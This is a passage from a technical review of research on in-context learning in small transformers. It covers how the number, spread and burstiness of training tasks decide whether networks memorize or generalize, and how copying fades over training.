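| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers, width 512 | 8 | 128 to 362 |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Carroll and colleagues classify networks by which predictor they resemble at the end of training, while Raventós and colleagues classify them by which predictor they move towards with more data. By Carroll and colleagues' criterion, the original base model stopped matching dMMSE at around 64 tasks, which is not far from 128. Between 64 and 16,384 tasks, it was between the two predictors, but more data still moved it back towards dMMSE.

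The direction test would also give a higher threshold for the 2-layer network. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, its loss on new tasks was lowest between 28,000 and 40,000 steps into a run of 150,000. The lowest point came near the end of the run only with 1,024 tasks or more. A threshold of 1,024 would still be at most one-sixteenth of the base model's.

The rest of the gap could have several causes, because the two experiments differ in more than depth and width. Carroll and colleagues halved the noise variance to 0.125, used larger batches and fewer steps, and kept the learning rate constant after the initial rise instead of letting it fall to zero. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

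Lack of storage seems an unlikely cause. Storing 362 tasks with 8 coefficients each takes 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights. It also saw each task about 424,000 times. But the network must also compare every stored task with the context, and Carroll and colleagues do not rule out that two layers are too few to do this well. When they compared four 2-layer networks of different sizes, the threshold rose only slightly with size.

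Simpler networks can have far lower thresholds. Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed a transformer with a single layer of linear attention and found that it switches from memorizing to generalizing when the number of tasks equals the number of coefficients, which would mean 8 tasks in 8 dimensions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that this transition persists when some directions are more common than others among the training tasks, and that it occurs at the same number of training tasks regardless of which tasks the test uses.

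Training on more tasks helps fairly consistently across experiments, but the number of tasks needed varies much more. Gu and colleagues found this benefit for single-index targets, where the output is a nonlinear function of the weighted sum w·x. They trained on 24 to 192 tasks in 24 dimensions and kept the total number of sequences at 1.2 million. More tasks narrowed the performance gap between seen and new tasks in both kinds of network they studied. In a kernel learner, which works with fixed features of the input, performance on new tasks improved at the expense of seen ones. In a feature learner, which can adapt its features, more tasks mainly improved performance on new tasks.

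### How similar the tasks are

In all these experiments, the training tasks come from the whole family, and new tasks are drawn from the same distribution. Variety is measured by the number of tasks, so a thousand nearly identical tasks would still count as a thousand. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), instead measures variety by how far apart the tasks are.

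Their tasks are vectors of 10 coefficients with length 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers pick one point as the pole and train only on tasks within an angle φ of it, a region called a cap, like the area around the North Pole. A 15° cap contains very similar tasks, a 90° cap is half the sphere, and a 180° cap is all of it. The main experiment uses 12 caps, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and draws a new task from the cap for every sequence. The network therefore cannot memorize a list of tasks, but it can specialize in the region they come from.

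The researchers test on narrow bands at different distances from the pole. The hardest band starts at 175°, almost exactly opposite the pole, so its coefficients are nearly the negatives of those at the pole.

Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and got worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or more did almost equally well everywhere, including the far side of the sphere. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

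In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of all tasks and a cap of 135° contains over 99%. Training therefore leaves out only a small region, but tasks in that region can be far from any training task. A test task at 175°, for example, is 55° away from the nearest task in a 120° cap. The share of tasks in the cap cannot determine where the transition occurs, because Goddard and colleagues repeated the experiment in other dimensions and the transition stayed near 120°, even in three dimensions, where a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere. Using two, three or ten layers made no difference either. The threshold in K, by contrast, rises with dimension and, in small models, with depth.

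A predictor restricted to tasks inside the training cap could not match tasks on the far side of the sphere. If the true task were at 175° and the predictor had to choose from a 120° cap, its best choice would be on the cap's edge, with an expected squared error of about 0.85. The transformers had lower error than this. Even those trained on 45° caps, which cover less than 1% of the sphere, did somewhat better outside their cap than such a predictor could.

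With few examples in the context, networks trained on narrow caps predicted tasks from their cap better than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the coefficients. With many examples, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares at all context lengths, but their error never fell exactly to zero after ten noiseless examples, as the error of least squares does. The trade-off from specializing resembles the one between dMMSE and ridge.

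To see how the spread of tasks interacts with their number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks. They combined the 12 caps with ten values of K, from 4 to 2,048, and repeated every combination four times. They scored each network on new tasks inside its cap and on tasks at the far side of the sphere, and counted a loss below 1% of the possible maximum as success. The results fall into three regions:

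- With few tasks, networks fail on new tasks even inside the cap. This is memorization in the sense of the earlier experiments.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, networks handle new tasks inside the cap and fail outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, networks succeed everywhere.

A large K therefore does not guarantee a general rule, because the network may have learned a rule that works only for tasks like those it saw. A wide cap does not guarantee one either, because at the same K its tasks are spread more thinly. Networks trained on few tasks from wide caps did poorly even on new tasks from the same cap. The boundary of success on the far side is diagonal in the diagram, so it depends on both K and the width of the cap.

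These networks each trained on 7.4 million sequences, about one-seventeenth as many as the standard base model of Raventós and colleagues. The diagram shows the networks only after that much training, so it doesn't show whether more data would push them towards memorization or away from it.

The same kind of transition appears outside linear regression, but at different angles. When the network had to predict a yes-or-no label that depends on the sign of w·x, the transition came at about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also used tasks that are themselves tiny neural networks with 12 weights. The transition came at about 60° when they drew all 12 weights as one point on a single sphere, and at about 135° when they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere. The tasks were the same kind of function either way, so the critical angle depends on how the experimenter describes the tasks. In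 linear regression, the angle is a natural measure of similarity because it determines how closely two tasks' outputs agree, but for nonlinear tasks, two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute nearly the same thing.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a more exact condition for success outside the training region. They consider training tasks that lie in a few subspaces. In three dimensions, for instance, the tasks might all lie on one of two lines. The span of the two lines is the plane that contains both, and it includes many tasks that never occur in training. For one layer of linear attention, they prove that a fully trained network handles any task in the span once the context is long enough. Outside the span it fails, with an expected squared error of

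q sin²(θ) + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span, θ is the angle between the test tasks and the span, and σ² is the noise variance. With q = 10, tasks at 30° to the span add 2.5 to the error. At 90° they add 10, which is no better than answering zero every time.

They checked this on linear regression in 20 dimensions, training a 6-layer transformer on tasks from two separate 5-dimensional subspaces. The transformer handled mixtures of the two but did increasingly worse as the test tasks tilted out of the combined 10-dimensional space. Experiments with curves built from cosines and from polynomials gave the same pattern. The network could learn combinations of three basic curves from context after training on all three separately, but not after training on only one.

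The condition explains why a network fails on directions it has never seen, but it doesn't explain the transition at 120°. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that tilt slightly in every direction, so its span is the whole ten-dimensional space. According to this theory, a network trained on any cap should succeed everywhere if its context is long enough. Goddard and colleagues gave their networks 50 examples for 10 unknown coefficients, but those trained on narrow caps did not succeed everywhere. Either the contexts were too short for narrow caps, or full transformers specialize in ways that linear attention cannot.

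### Several families at once

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) uses "task diversity" in another sense, to mean the number of task families, such as linear regression, quadratic regression and logical puzzles. Within each family, every sequence gets a newly drawn task, so the network again has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. The paper studies how long a network takes to learn to use the context at all.

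Transformers trained on such problems typically make almost no progress for thousands of steps, a stretch called a plateau, and then improve abruptly. Kim and colleagues found that a network learning six families leaves the plateau sooner than a network learning one. The table gives the average number of steps before the network left the plateau for linear regression and for sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of the values at two hidden positions in a string of ten plus and minus ones.

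| Families trained together | Linear regression | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

The families shared each batch equally, so the reduction in linear regression data is larger than the table suggests. With six families, only a sixth of the sequences were linear regression, and the network needed about 1/110 as many of them as when it trained on linear regression alone. The effect also appeared with unequal shares and in Mamba and Hyena, two sequence models that are not transformers.

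During the plateau, the networks had already learned to recognize the task family from the context and give the best answer available without knowing the particular task. For linear regression with coefficients that average zero, that answer is always zero. The networks could not yet work out the individual task from its examples.

Kim and colleagues propose that the families share some common structure, that training is slow because this structure takes a long time to learn, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to find. As evidence, they report that a network trained on one family until it left the plateau then learned another family quickly. They could not say what the common structure is. One candidate was the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. But training first on a lookup problem that such a circuit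 solves did not noticeably shorten the later plateaus. The speed-up also has exceptions, such as sequences generated by random automata, which are simple rule-following machines. These sequences helped the network learn the other families, but it learned them no faster when it trained on the other families too.

Kwon and colleagues reproduce the effect mathematically in linear attention. They compare training on two subspaces that share some directions with training on a single distribution that covers the same span evenly. The shared directions occur in both halves of the mixed data, so they carry twice the signal and the network learns them first. Learning them enlarges a weight that scales the network's whole output, so the network learns the remaining directions sooner than it otherwise would. Similarly, a 6-layer transformer trained on two kinds of regression first learned tasks that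 used only 5 of the 10 coefficients, and soon afterwards those that used all 10.

However, the effect is much smaller in the theory than in experiments. In the theory, two overlapping subspaces shorten the plateau by at most about 17%. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, adding one other family shortened the plateau for linear regression by about 60% on average.

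## Experiments with urns, Markov chains and labelled items

Like transformers trained on linear regression, those trained on urns, Markov chains and labelled images begin to generalize when the number of training tasks, K, is large enough. The number they need ranges from under a hundred to several thousand, depending partly on how long researchers trained them before measuring. With labelled images, how common each class is and whether it repeats within a sequence also matter.

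### Maps of behaviour for three task families

Wurgaft and colleagues mapped the switch for urns, regression and classification. Each map covers 11 values of K, from 4 to 4,096, and up to 100,000 training steps. Each point shows the network's relative distance, which runs from 0, when its predictions are like those of the generalizing predictor G, to 1, when they are like those of the memorizing predictor M. The larger sets of tasks contain the smaller ones, so the run with 128 urns includes all the urns from the run with 64.

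The maps for all three families split into two regions. Networks trained on few tasks end up close to M, and networks trained on many tasks stay close to G. For a range of K in between, a network first predicts like G and later like M, as in regression with 64 tasks and classification with 512 items. This range is narrow in classification, and often only one or two of the tested values of K fall inside it.

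The time a network takes to cross into memorization rises steeply with the number of tasks. To observe the crossing with 256 and 512 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million and 10 million steps and decayed the learning rate. They expect networks trained on more tasks to cross eventually, as long as M and G make clearly different predictions. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, expect networks above the threshold to keep generalizing.

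The urn networks have a single layer and never form the copying circuits called induction heads. The urn maps show that these networks can still lose the ability to generalize, although some earlier accounts of that loss relied on induction heads.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with feedforward widths of 32, 256 and 512, and found that wider networks still memorized at higher values of K, where narrower ones generalized.

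The same two regions appeared in all 72 maps, which covered different sequence lengths and numbers of dimensions. It is not obvious from the ideal predictors which way changing either one should move the boundary. A longer sequence increases M's total advantage on seen tasks but lowers its average advantage per prediction, because most of the advantage comes in the first few draws. With more colours, an unknown urn takes longer to estimate, so storing urns helps more, but each stored urn requires more numbers.

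### Four strategies for Markov chains

Unlike draws from an urn, the states in a Markov chain carry information in their order. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains with 10 possible states each. Every training sequence was a newly sampled walk, 512 states long, through one of the chains.

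A network can summarize such a walk by its unigrams, meaning how often each single state appears, or by its bigrams, meaning how often each state follows each other state. With either kind of count, it can retrieve the stored chains that fit best, or it can infer the probabilities from the counts alone. This gives four strategies:

- Unigram inference predicts each state in proportion to how often it has appeared so far, whatever the current state is.
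- Bigram inference looks at what followed earlier visits to the current state. This is G for Markov chains.
- Unigram retrieval weights each stored chain by how well its long-run state frequencies match the walk, then averages the chains' transition probabilities for the current state.
- Bigram retrieval does the same, but weights each chain by the probability it gives to the observed moves. This is M.

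Suppose a network has stored two chains, each with states A and B. One chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. Both spend half their time in each state. The table gives the probability each strategy assigns to B as the next state after AAAABBBB and after the same letters in a different order.

| Strategy | After AAAABBBB | After ABBABAAB |
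|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In AAAABBBB, B followed B three times and A never followed B, so bigram inference gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8 of coming next. The sequence is about 59,000 times more likely under the chain that tends to stay in the same state than under the other chain, so bigram retrieval uses the first chain's probability of 0.9. The unigram strategies make the same predictions for both sequences.

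Park and colleagues based a test on this difference. They shuffled the states in the context and measured how much worse the network then estimated the true transition probabilities. Shuffling keeps the unigram counts but destroys the bigram counts, so a large increase in error means that the network was using bigrams.

A second test distinguishes retrieval from inference. The researchers drew another K chains that were not used in training. They then gave the network a walk from a chain in neither set and checked whether its predictions were closer to a chain in the training set or to one in the unseen set. The predictions should be closer to the training set if the network retrieves, and no closer to either set if it infers.

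The two tests divided the training runs into four regions, and in each region the network's predictions were closest to the formula for the expected strategy. Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of the four formulas to the networks' predictions on seen chains, with almost no error. The same weights predicted how well the networks would do on new chains, which were not used in the fit. This is better evidence than the close fit, because strategies that look alike on seen chains can differ greatly on new ones.

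### Two thresholds for Markov chains

After 839 training steps, the networks' error on new chains fell slowly as K increased towards 64, then dropped abruptly. With more than 64 chains, they did almost equally well on seen and new chains.

That measurement came very early in a run of about 108,000 steps. With 64 chains, the network began to shift from bigram inference to bigram retrieval after about 1,000 steps, and its predictions on new chains got worse. Park and colleagues observed this decline mostly between 32 and 1,024 chains. The abrupt change at 64 chains therefore marks where generalization appears early in training, but more chains are needed for it to last.

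Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four strategies and estimated two thresholds. Bigram inference first appeared in their networks at about 94 chains. They extrapolated that generalization would become permanent only above about 7,000 chains, based on how long networks trained on fewer chains took to start memorizing.

This distinction matters for comparisons with regression. Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold by whether more data moved a network towards ridge regression or away from it, so their threshold is closer in meaning to the second of these numbers than to the first. Comparing their 16,384 tasks with Park and colleagues' 64 chains would exaggerate the difference between the two problems.

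The first threshold also depends on the network's width. When Park and colleagues quadrupled the length of the vectors from 64 numbers to 256, bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 chains or more, 16 times as many as before. They conclude that retrieval develops relatively faster in a wider network, before bigram inference can take over. Like the urn maps, this result links greater width with more memorization.

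The researchers also changed the input format. Normally each input item is one state. When each item instead encoded the latest transition between states, the network could count pairs without first using attention to combine neighbouring states, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. The researchers suggest that unigram retrieval normally comes first because it is easier to compute, although bigram retrieval predicts the training data better.

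When the chains had 2 states instead of 10, bigram inference almost never became the dominant strategy, even with 2,048 chains. The smaller problem therefore favoured memorization, unlike in regression, where using fewer coefficients lowered the threshold for generalization.

This may be partly because a two-state chain has only two free probabilities, which makes it easy to store. But 2,048 such chains cover the possibilities densely, with typical gaps of about 0.02 between neighbouring probabilities. Retrieval and inference then give similar answers, so a network that retrieves would still do well on new chains.

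With 10 states, the stored chains are much further apart. Park and colleagues show that the stored chain nearest to a new one is usually a worse guess than the average of all the stored chains. A longer context can therefore worsen the predictions of a network that retrieves, as it did for M on the new urn, because the network goes from averaging many chains to using a single wrong one.

### Generated image tasks and differences between runs

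The first evidence that the number of tasks matters came from image classification, a year before the regression experiments. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) generated tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image in the same random way and randomly reassigned the ten labels. The network received a sequence of images from one task and had to label each one using the earlier images and their labels.

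As the number of tasks increased, the networks' behaviour went through three phases:

- With few tasks, the network did as well on the first image of a sequence as on the last, but only for seen tasks. It apparently recognized the task from a single image.
- With more tasks, accuracy on seen tasks improved during the sequence, as if the network needed several examples to identify the task. It still did not improve on new tasks.
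- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also improved during sequences from new tasks.

In both phases without generalization, the network memorizes in the sense of M, because it can handle only the tasks it has stored. The phases differ in how much context the network needs to identify a task.

After 99 labelled examples, a transformer trained on digit tasks correctly labelled about 74% of images in new digit tasks and 62% in tasks made from pictures of clothing. The learned procedure therefore worked on a kind of image absent from its training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. The other learning methods in the comparison also did poorly on these photographs with so few examples.

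Kirsch and colleagues then trained 32 copies of a smaller network at each of several values of K near the transition. Each copy had a different random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. At around 6,000 tasks, some copies memorized and others generalized, with almost none in between. With more tasks, all of them generalized.

Gibson and colleagues found the same kind of split with Markov chains. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains each. Some developed bigram inference quickly, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. Averaging such runs would make the networks look half memorizing and half generalizing, though hardly any individual network is. A smooth curve of average performance against K can therefore hide an abrupt switch in each network.

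In image classification, unlike in regression, the copies that generalized had a lower training loss than those that memorized. Storing all the tasks had become too hard for a network of that size, so its loss while memorizing rose with K. The image experiments therefore support the claim that more tasks lead to generalization, but they do not reproduce the puzzling result from regression, where networks generalized even though memorizing would have fit their training data better.

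Adding tasks could also prevent learning. Many runs spent a long time on a plateau, which grew longer as K increased. When Kirsch and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, networks with too many tasks and too small a batch had still neither memorized nor generalized. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using one fixed assignment of labels in part of each batch removed it, perhaps because the network could memorize that easy case first.

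This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that diversity shortens the plateau, but they varied the number of problem families, while Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks within one family.

Later work has challenged another of the 2022 findings, that larger transformers generalize more readily. Park and colleagues got a similar result with Markov chains when they trained every network for 10,000 steps. But a larger network learns more and uses more computation in each step. When the researchers gave every network the same total computation, the smaller ones generalized more reliably, even though they trained for far more steps and so had more time to return to retrieval.

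Park and colleagues argue that the same confusion explains the earlier image results. That is plausible, but they tested it only on Markov chains. Unlike the Markov chains, the image tasks had become hard enough to memorize that the training loss rose, so extra size might help there for other reasons.

### Repeated, rare and common classes

Also in 2022, Chan and colleagues asked which properties of the training data lead to in-context learning. In their handwritten-character experiments, each character class kept the same label throughout training. A network could store the labels in its weights, as M does, or copy the label from another example of the same class in the context, as G does.

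Copying works only if the query's class appears in the context. The researchers therefore varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together, as a person's name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight context examples belonged to the same class as the query. Another three belonged to a single different class, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the classes were random.

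A higher proportion of bursty sequences made the networks better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Rotating and mirroring the characters raised the number of classes to 12,800 and strengthened the effect. However, some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so they ended up with more than one label.

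Giving a class more than one label can itself encourage a model to copy labels from its context. In another experiment, Chan and colleagues gave each class several possible labels but used only one of them in each sequence. In-context learning improved because the model could no longer memorize a single correct label for each class.

Networks also relied more on the context and less on their weights when each class had varied images, either noisy ones or drawings by 20 different people, instead of a single fixed image. The variety made both methods harder, but it hampered in-weights learning more.

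In most of these experiments, a network that was good at one kind of learning was poor at the other. Language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because some words are very common and most are rare. They made the frequency of the class with rank r proportional to 1/r<sup>α</sup>, a Zipfian distribution. A larger α makes the distribution more uneven.

With α = 0, all 12,800 classes were equally common, and the network learned to use the context but did not store the labels. Around α = 1, it stored the labels of the ten most common classes and still used the context to label new classes. With a more uneven distribution, it lost the ability to learn in context. It did not memorize the rare classes at any value of α.

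An exponent of α = 1 may work because the common classes then appear often enough to memorize, while most draws still come from classes too rare for that. The ten most common classes make up less than 0.1% of draws at α = 0, about 29% at α = 1 and over 99% at α = 3. English word frequencies also have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

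These findings fit the later maps of Wurgaft and colleagues, where more labelled items also make a network behave more like G. In their version, the query always repeats an item from the context, so copying is always possible, and K can determine the outcome even when burstiness stays the same.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that burstiness encourages in-context learning. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that networks trained with more repetition tend to skip an early phase in which they store pairs in their weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) concludes from the earlier literature that in-context learning takes much more training or never appears when the data lack repetition, rare items and variation within classes.

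The trade-off with in-weights learning has replicated less well. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) compares three levels of repetition in image sequences. More repetition improved in-context learning, but in-weights learning differed only early in training and ended up about the same at all three levels. The trade-off that Chan and colleagues found may therefore depend on the data or the length of training.

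Other researchers have split burstiness into parts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes how often a pair of items recurs from how reliably the second item follows the first. The bursty sequences of 2022 increased both, so those experiments cannot separate their effects. *Contrast Matters* (2026) replaces exact repetition with degrees of similarity, which suits ordinary language tasks better. It also finds that the examples within a context need to differ from each other, or a network may learn to copy labels regardless of which example matches. The second repeated class in the 2022 design already supplied some of this contrast.

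Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. These never learned in context, even with the same data and number of parameters as the transformers. Kirsch and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their image tasks, performance depended more on how much information a network could carry forward than on its number of parameters. A transformer can carry forward much more because attention gives it access to every earlier item.

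### What predictions leave open

Wurgaft and colleagues, Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues compare a network's predictions with those of known formulas, so the strategies they find depend partly on which formulas they include. In the image experiments, the strategy is instead inferred from accuracy on different kinds of test sequence. Park and colleagues also tried two more retrieval formulas for Markov chains but left them out of the main analysis because they added little. One of the two received a small weight at large K, where its predictions overlapped with those of unigram inference.

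Even a perfect match does not show how the network computes its answer. Gibson and colleagues show that the type of circuit their networks use for bigram retrieval can also perform bigram inference in some architectures. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions on new chains but compute them differently.

The maps also do not show why one strategy replaces another. Wurgaft and colleagues and Park and colleagues both found that wider networks memorize more tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that this happens because wider networks have a weaker preference for simple solutions, whereas Park and colleagues propose that wider networks learn retrieval sooner. A wider network also has more room to store tasks, which would shift the boundary in the same direction. Because widening a network can change both its storage capacity and its learning speed, these experiments cannot distinguish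 between the explanations.

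## Measurements of the same model throughout training

A network can get worse at new tasks as it trains, even while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers found this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at many points in training. In transient generalization, earlier checkpoints predict like the generalizing predictor G and later ones like the memorizing predictor M.

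### Labelled images over 50 million steps

Chan and colleagues ended their 2022 runs on handwritten characters after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using settings that had strongly encouraged in-context learning in the 2022 runs.

Their network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 character classes, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could answer every query either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. The researchers tested copying and recall separately, as in 2022. The copying test used the labels 0 and 1, and the recall test left the query's class out of the context.

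Accuracy on the copying test peaked some time after 500,000 steps, and with further training the network lost the ability to copy. Accuracy on the recall test rose very slowly. The network still answered the training queries correctly and its training loss kept falling, so neither measure reflected the decline in copying.

Chan and colleagues also saw copying fade in 2022, but only when some training queries had no match in the context. The network could not answer those queries by copying, so it had to store labels. In the longer runs, copying faded even though the network could answer every training query that way.

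With more classes, copying peaked higher and declined more slowly. When some classes were moderately more common than others, copying peaked later and again declined slowly. Adding layers had no consistent effect. Copying also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, although the task was still to label single items.

Wider networks reached higher peaks and lost the ability more slowly. The urn and Markov chain experiments might suggest the opposite, since wider networks memorized more in them. The researchers suggest that copying and recall compete for room in the vectors that carry information between layers, so wider vectors ease the competition. To check this, they trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. Extra width consistently improved recall but not copying, so wider networks are probably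 not just better at copying. These experiments differ from the urn and Markov chain experiments in so many other ways that width may not have the same effect in all of them.

They also tried L2 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They tried it because regularization may help cause grokking, the reverse of this fading. With a moderate penalty, copying no longer declined during the training they ran, but recall rose slightly and then faded. They infer that copying needs smaller weights than recall. With a much stronger penalty, copying faded again and recall never developed.

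Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not stop the fading, but weight decay on the feedforward layers or the image encoder reduced it. Earlier research had found that feedforward layers store learned associations, so this result fits the idea that stored labels displace copying.

### Regression networks that approach ridge and turn away

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found the same sequence in linear regression and called it forgetting. They trained the 8-layer network of Raventós and colleagues for 500,000 steps and tracked its loss on new tasks.

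With 128 to 2,048 tasks, this loss fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose. By the end, the network was somewhere between ridge and dMMSE. With 8 tasks or fewer, it never learned to handle new tasks, and with 4,096 or more, it matched ridge and stayed there. The paper is inconsistent about 16 to 64 tasks. Its main text reports partial generalization without forgetting, but its appendix describes a loss that falls and then rises.

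Forgetting occurred in networks of several sizes and with different learning rates. With 256 tasks or more, forgetting was greater in bigger networks. Forgetting also increased with the number of coefficients per task, which the researchers varied from 3 to 16.

The networks trained on 4,096 tasks or more may not have trained for long enough to forget. Raventós and colleagues found that doubling the data moved this network further from ridge even when it was trained on as many as 16,384 tasks. A network trained on 8,192 tasks can therefore show no decline during one run but end up further from ridge after a longer one.

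Carroll and colleagues traced the route that each of their two-layer networks took during training. They made their sets of tasks nested, so that every larger set contained all the smaller ones, and started all the networks from the same weights. Because all the sets shared one task, they could compare the networks on identical sequences from it. They used a method called joint trajectory principal component analysis:

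1. They gave each checkpoint the same 512 sequences from the shared task. With 16 predictions per sequence, this produced 8,192 numbers, which they treated as the coordinates of a single point.
2. They did this for about 2,200 checkpoints from each of 24 runs and pooled all the points.
3. They found the direction in which the pooled points were most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread.
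4. They plotted every checkpoint by its position along these two directions and joined the checkpoints of each run into a path.
5. They added the points where ridge and dMMSE would lie.

Pooling the runs before choosing the directions puts all the paths on the same axes. The first direction roughly tracked progress on the shared task. The second largely separated ridge from dMMSE, even though neither predictor was used to choose the directions.

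With very few tasks, the paths led straight to dMMSE. With 16 to 128 tasks, they passed near ridge before turning towards dMMSE, and the detour grew with the number of tasks. Above the threshold, they went to ridge and stayed there. The turn also came later as the number of tasks grew:

| Tasks (K) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour after 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
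| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

All the points on the map come from a task seen in training, so the detour towards ridge affects predictions on seen tasks as well as new ones. The second direction depends most on predictions made after two to four examples, when ridge and dMMSE still differ considerably.

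The map's two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so two networks can be close together on it and still make quite different predictions. This kind of analysis can also turn a random walk into a smooth curve with bends. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend towards ridge because the loss on new tasks, which they measured separately, reached its minimum at the same time.

### A fast version in Markov chains

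Park and colleagues saw the change much earlier in training. With 128 Markov chains, the error on both seen and new chains dropped sharply around step 600. The error then began to climb on new chains but not on seen ones.

In their runs, the error on seen chains, which is essentially the training loss, changed smoothly even when the network switched strategy, so the researchers detected the switches by fitting a mixture of their four strategies to the network's predictions. The order of the strategies also depended on the network's design. With learned position embeddings, a network trained on 128 chains relied on unigram retrieval for much longer before either bigram strategy appeared.

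### What replaces copying

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined how a network labels characters after it stops copying. They used a smaller network with two attention layers and no feedforward layers, trained on 12,800 classes. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a query. Copying still appeared and faded, so the effect does not require feedforward layers.

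The final network had stored in its weights which label belongs to each character, but it could use that knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context. When the correct label was present, even next to the wrong character, the network ranked it above the other label in the context 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network output it only 0.08% of the time. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall for short.

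Suppose training always paired character X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 31. The table gives each strategy's answer when the query is X.

| Labels in the context | Copying | Constrained recall | Plain recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | guess | 24 |
| Z is 24, Y is 25 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Z is 31, Y is 25 | guess | guess | 24 |

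Swapping the labels (fourth row) shows which strategy dominates when a network has both. Early in training, the network mostly gave the copied label. Later it gave each label about half the time, and eventually it gave only the stored one. The network had both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The usual copying test can miss the start of this change because constrained recall cannot produce an answer when the labels are 0 and 1. In a short run of one of the 2023 experiments, with 12,800 classes, the swapped-label test already showed a decline, but the usual test did not.

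The two strategies share the network's second layer. During copying, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it. The second layer finds the label whose attached character matches the query and copies that label to the output. Later, the first layer's attention at each label shifts from the preceding character to the label itself. The second layer still copies a matching label, but the match now depends on the pairs stored during training.

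Singh and colleagues tested this by combining layers from different checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, except very early in training. When they combined a first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones, the resulting models behaved like the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. So the change from copying to constrained recall happens almost entirely in the first layer.

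The shared layer also helps explain why copying appears at all. When the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, only copying could work, but a new network struggled to learn it. When they gave the network the second layer from a finished standard run, it quickly learned to copy.

Because that layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, the researchers also took second layers from a network whose training data allowed only constrained recall. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences also let a new network learn to copy, but earlier and later ones did not. Learning constrained recall thus produces a layer that copying can use, then makes it too specialized for recall. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

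In a further experiment, the researchers blocked the attention that copying needs. Constrained recall still developed almost as usual, so copying is not a necessary step toward it. They also retrained the network from the same starting weights but switched off the three first-layer attention heads that had supported copying in the original run. Copying appeared only slightly later, so it did not depend on those heads having favorable starting weights.

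They summarized the dynamics in a small mathematical model with four vectors. Copying needs a, b and c, and constrained recall needs d, b and c. The loss is

(E<sub>copy</sub> + μ) × E<sub>recall</sub> + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

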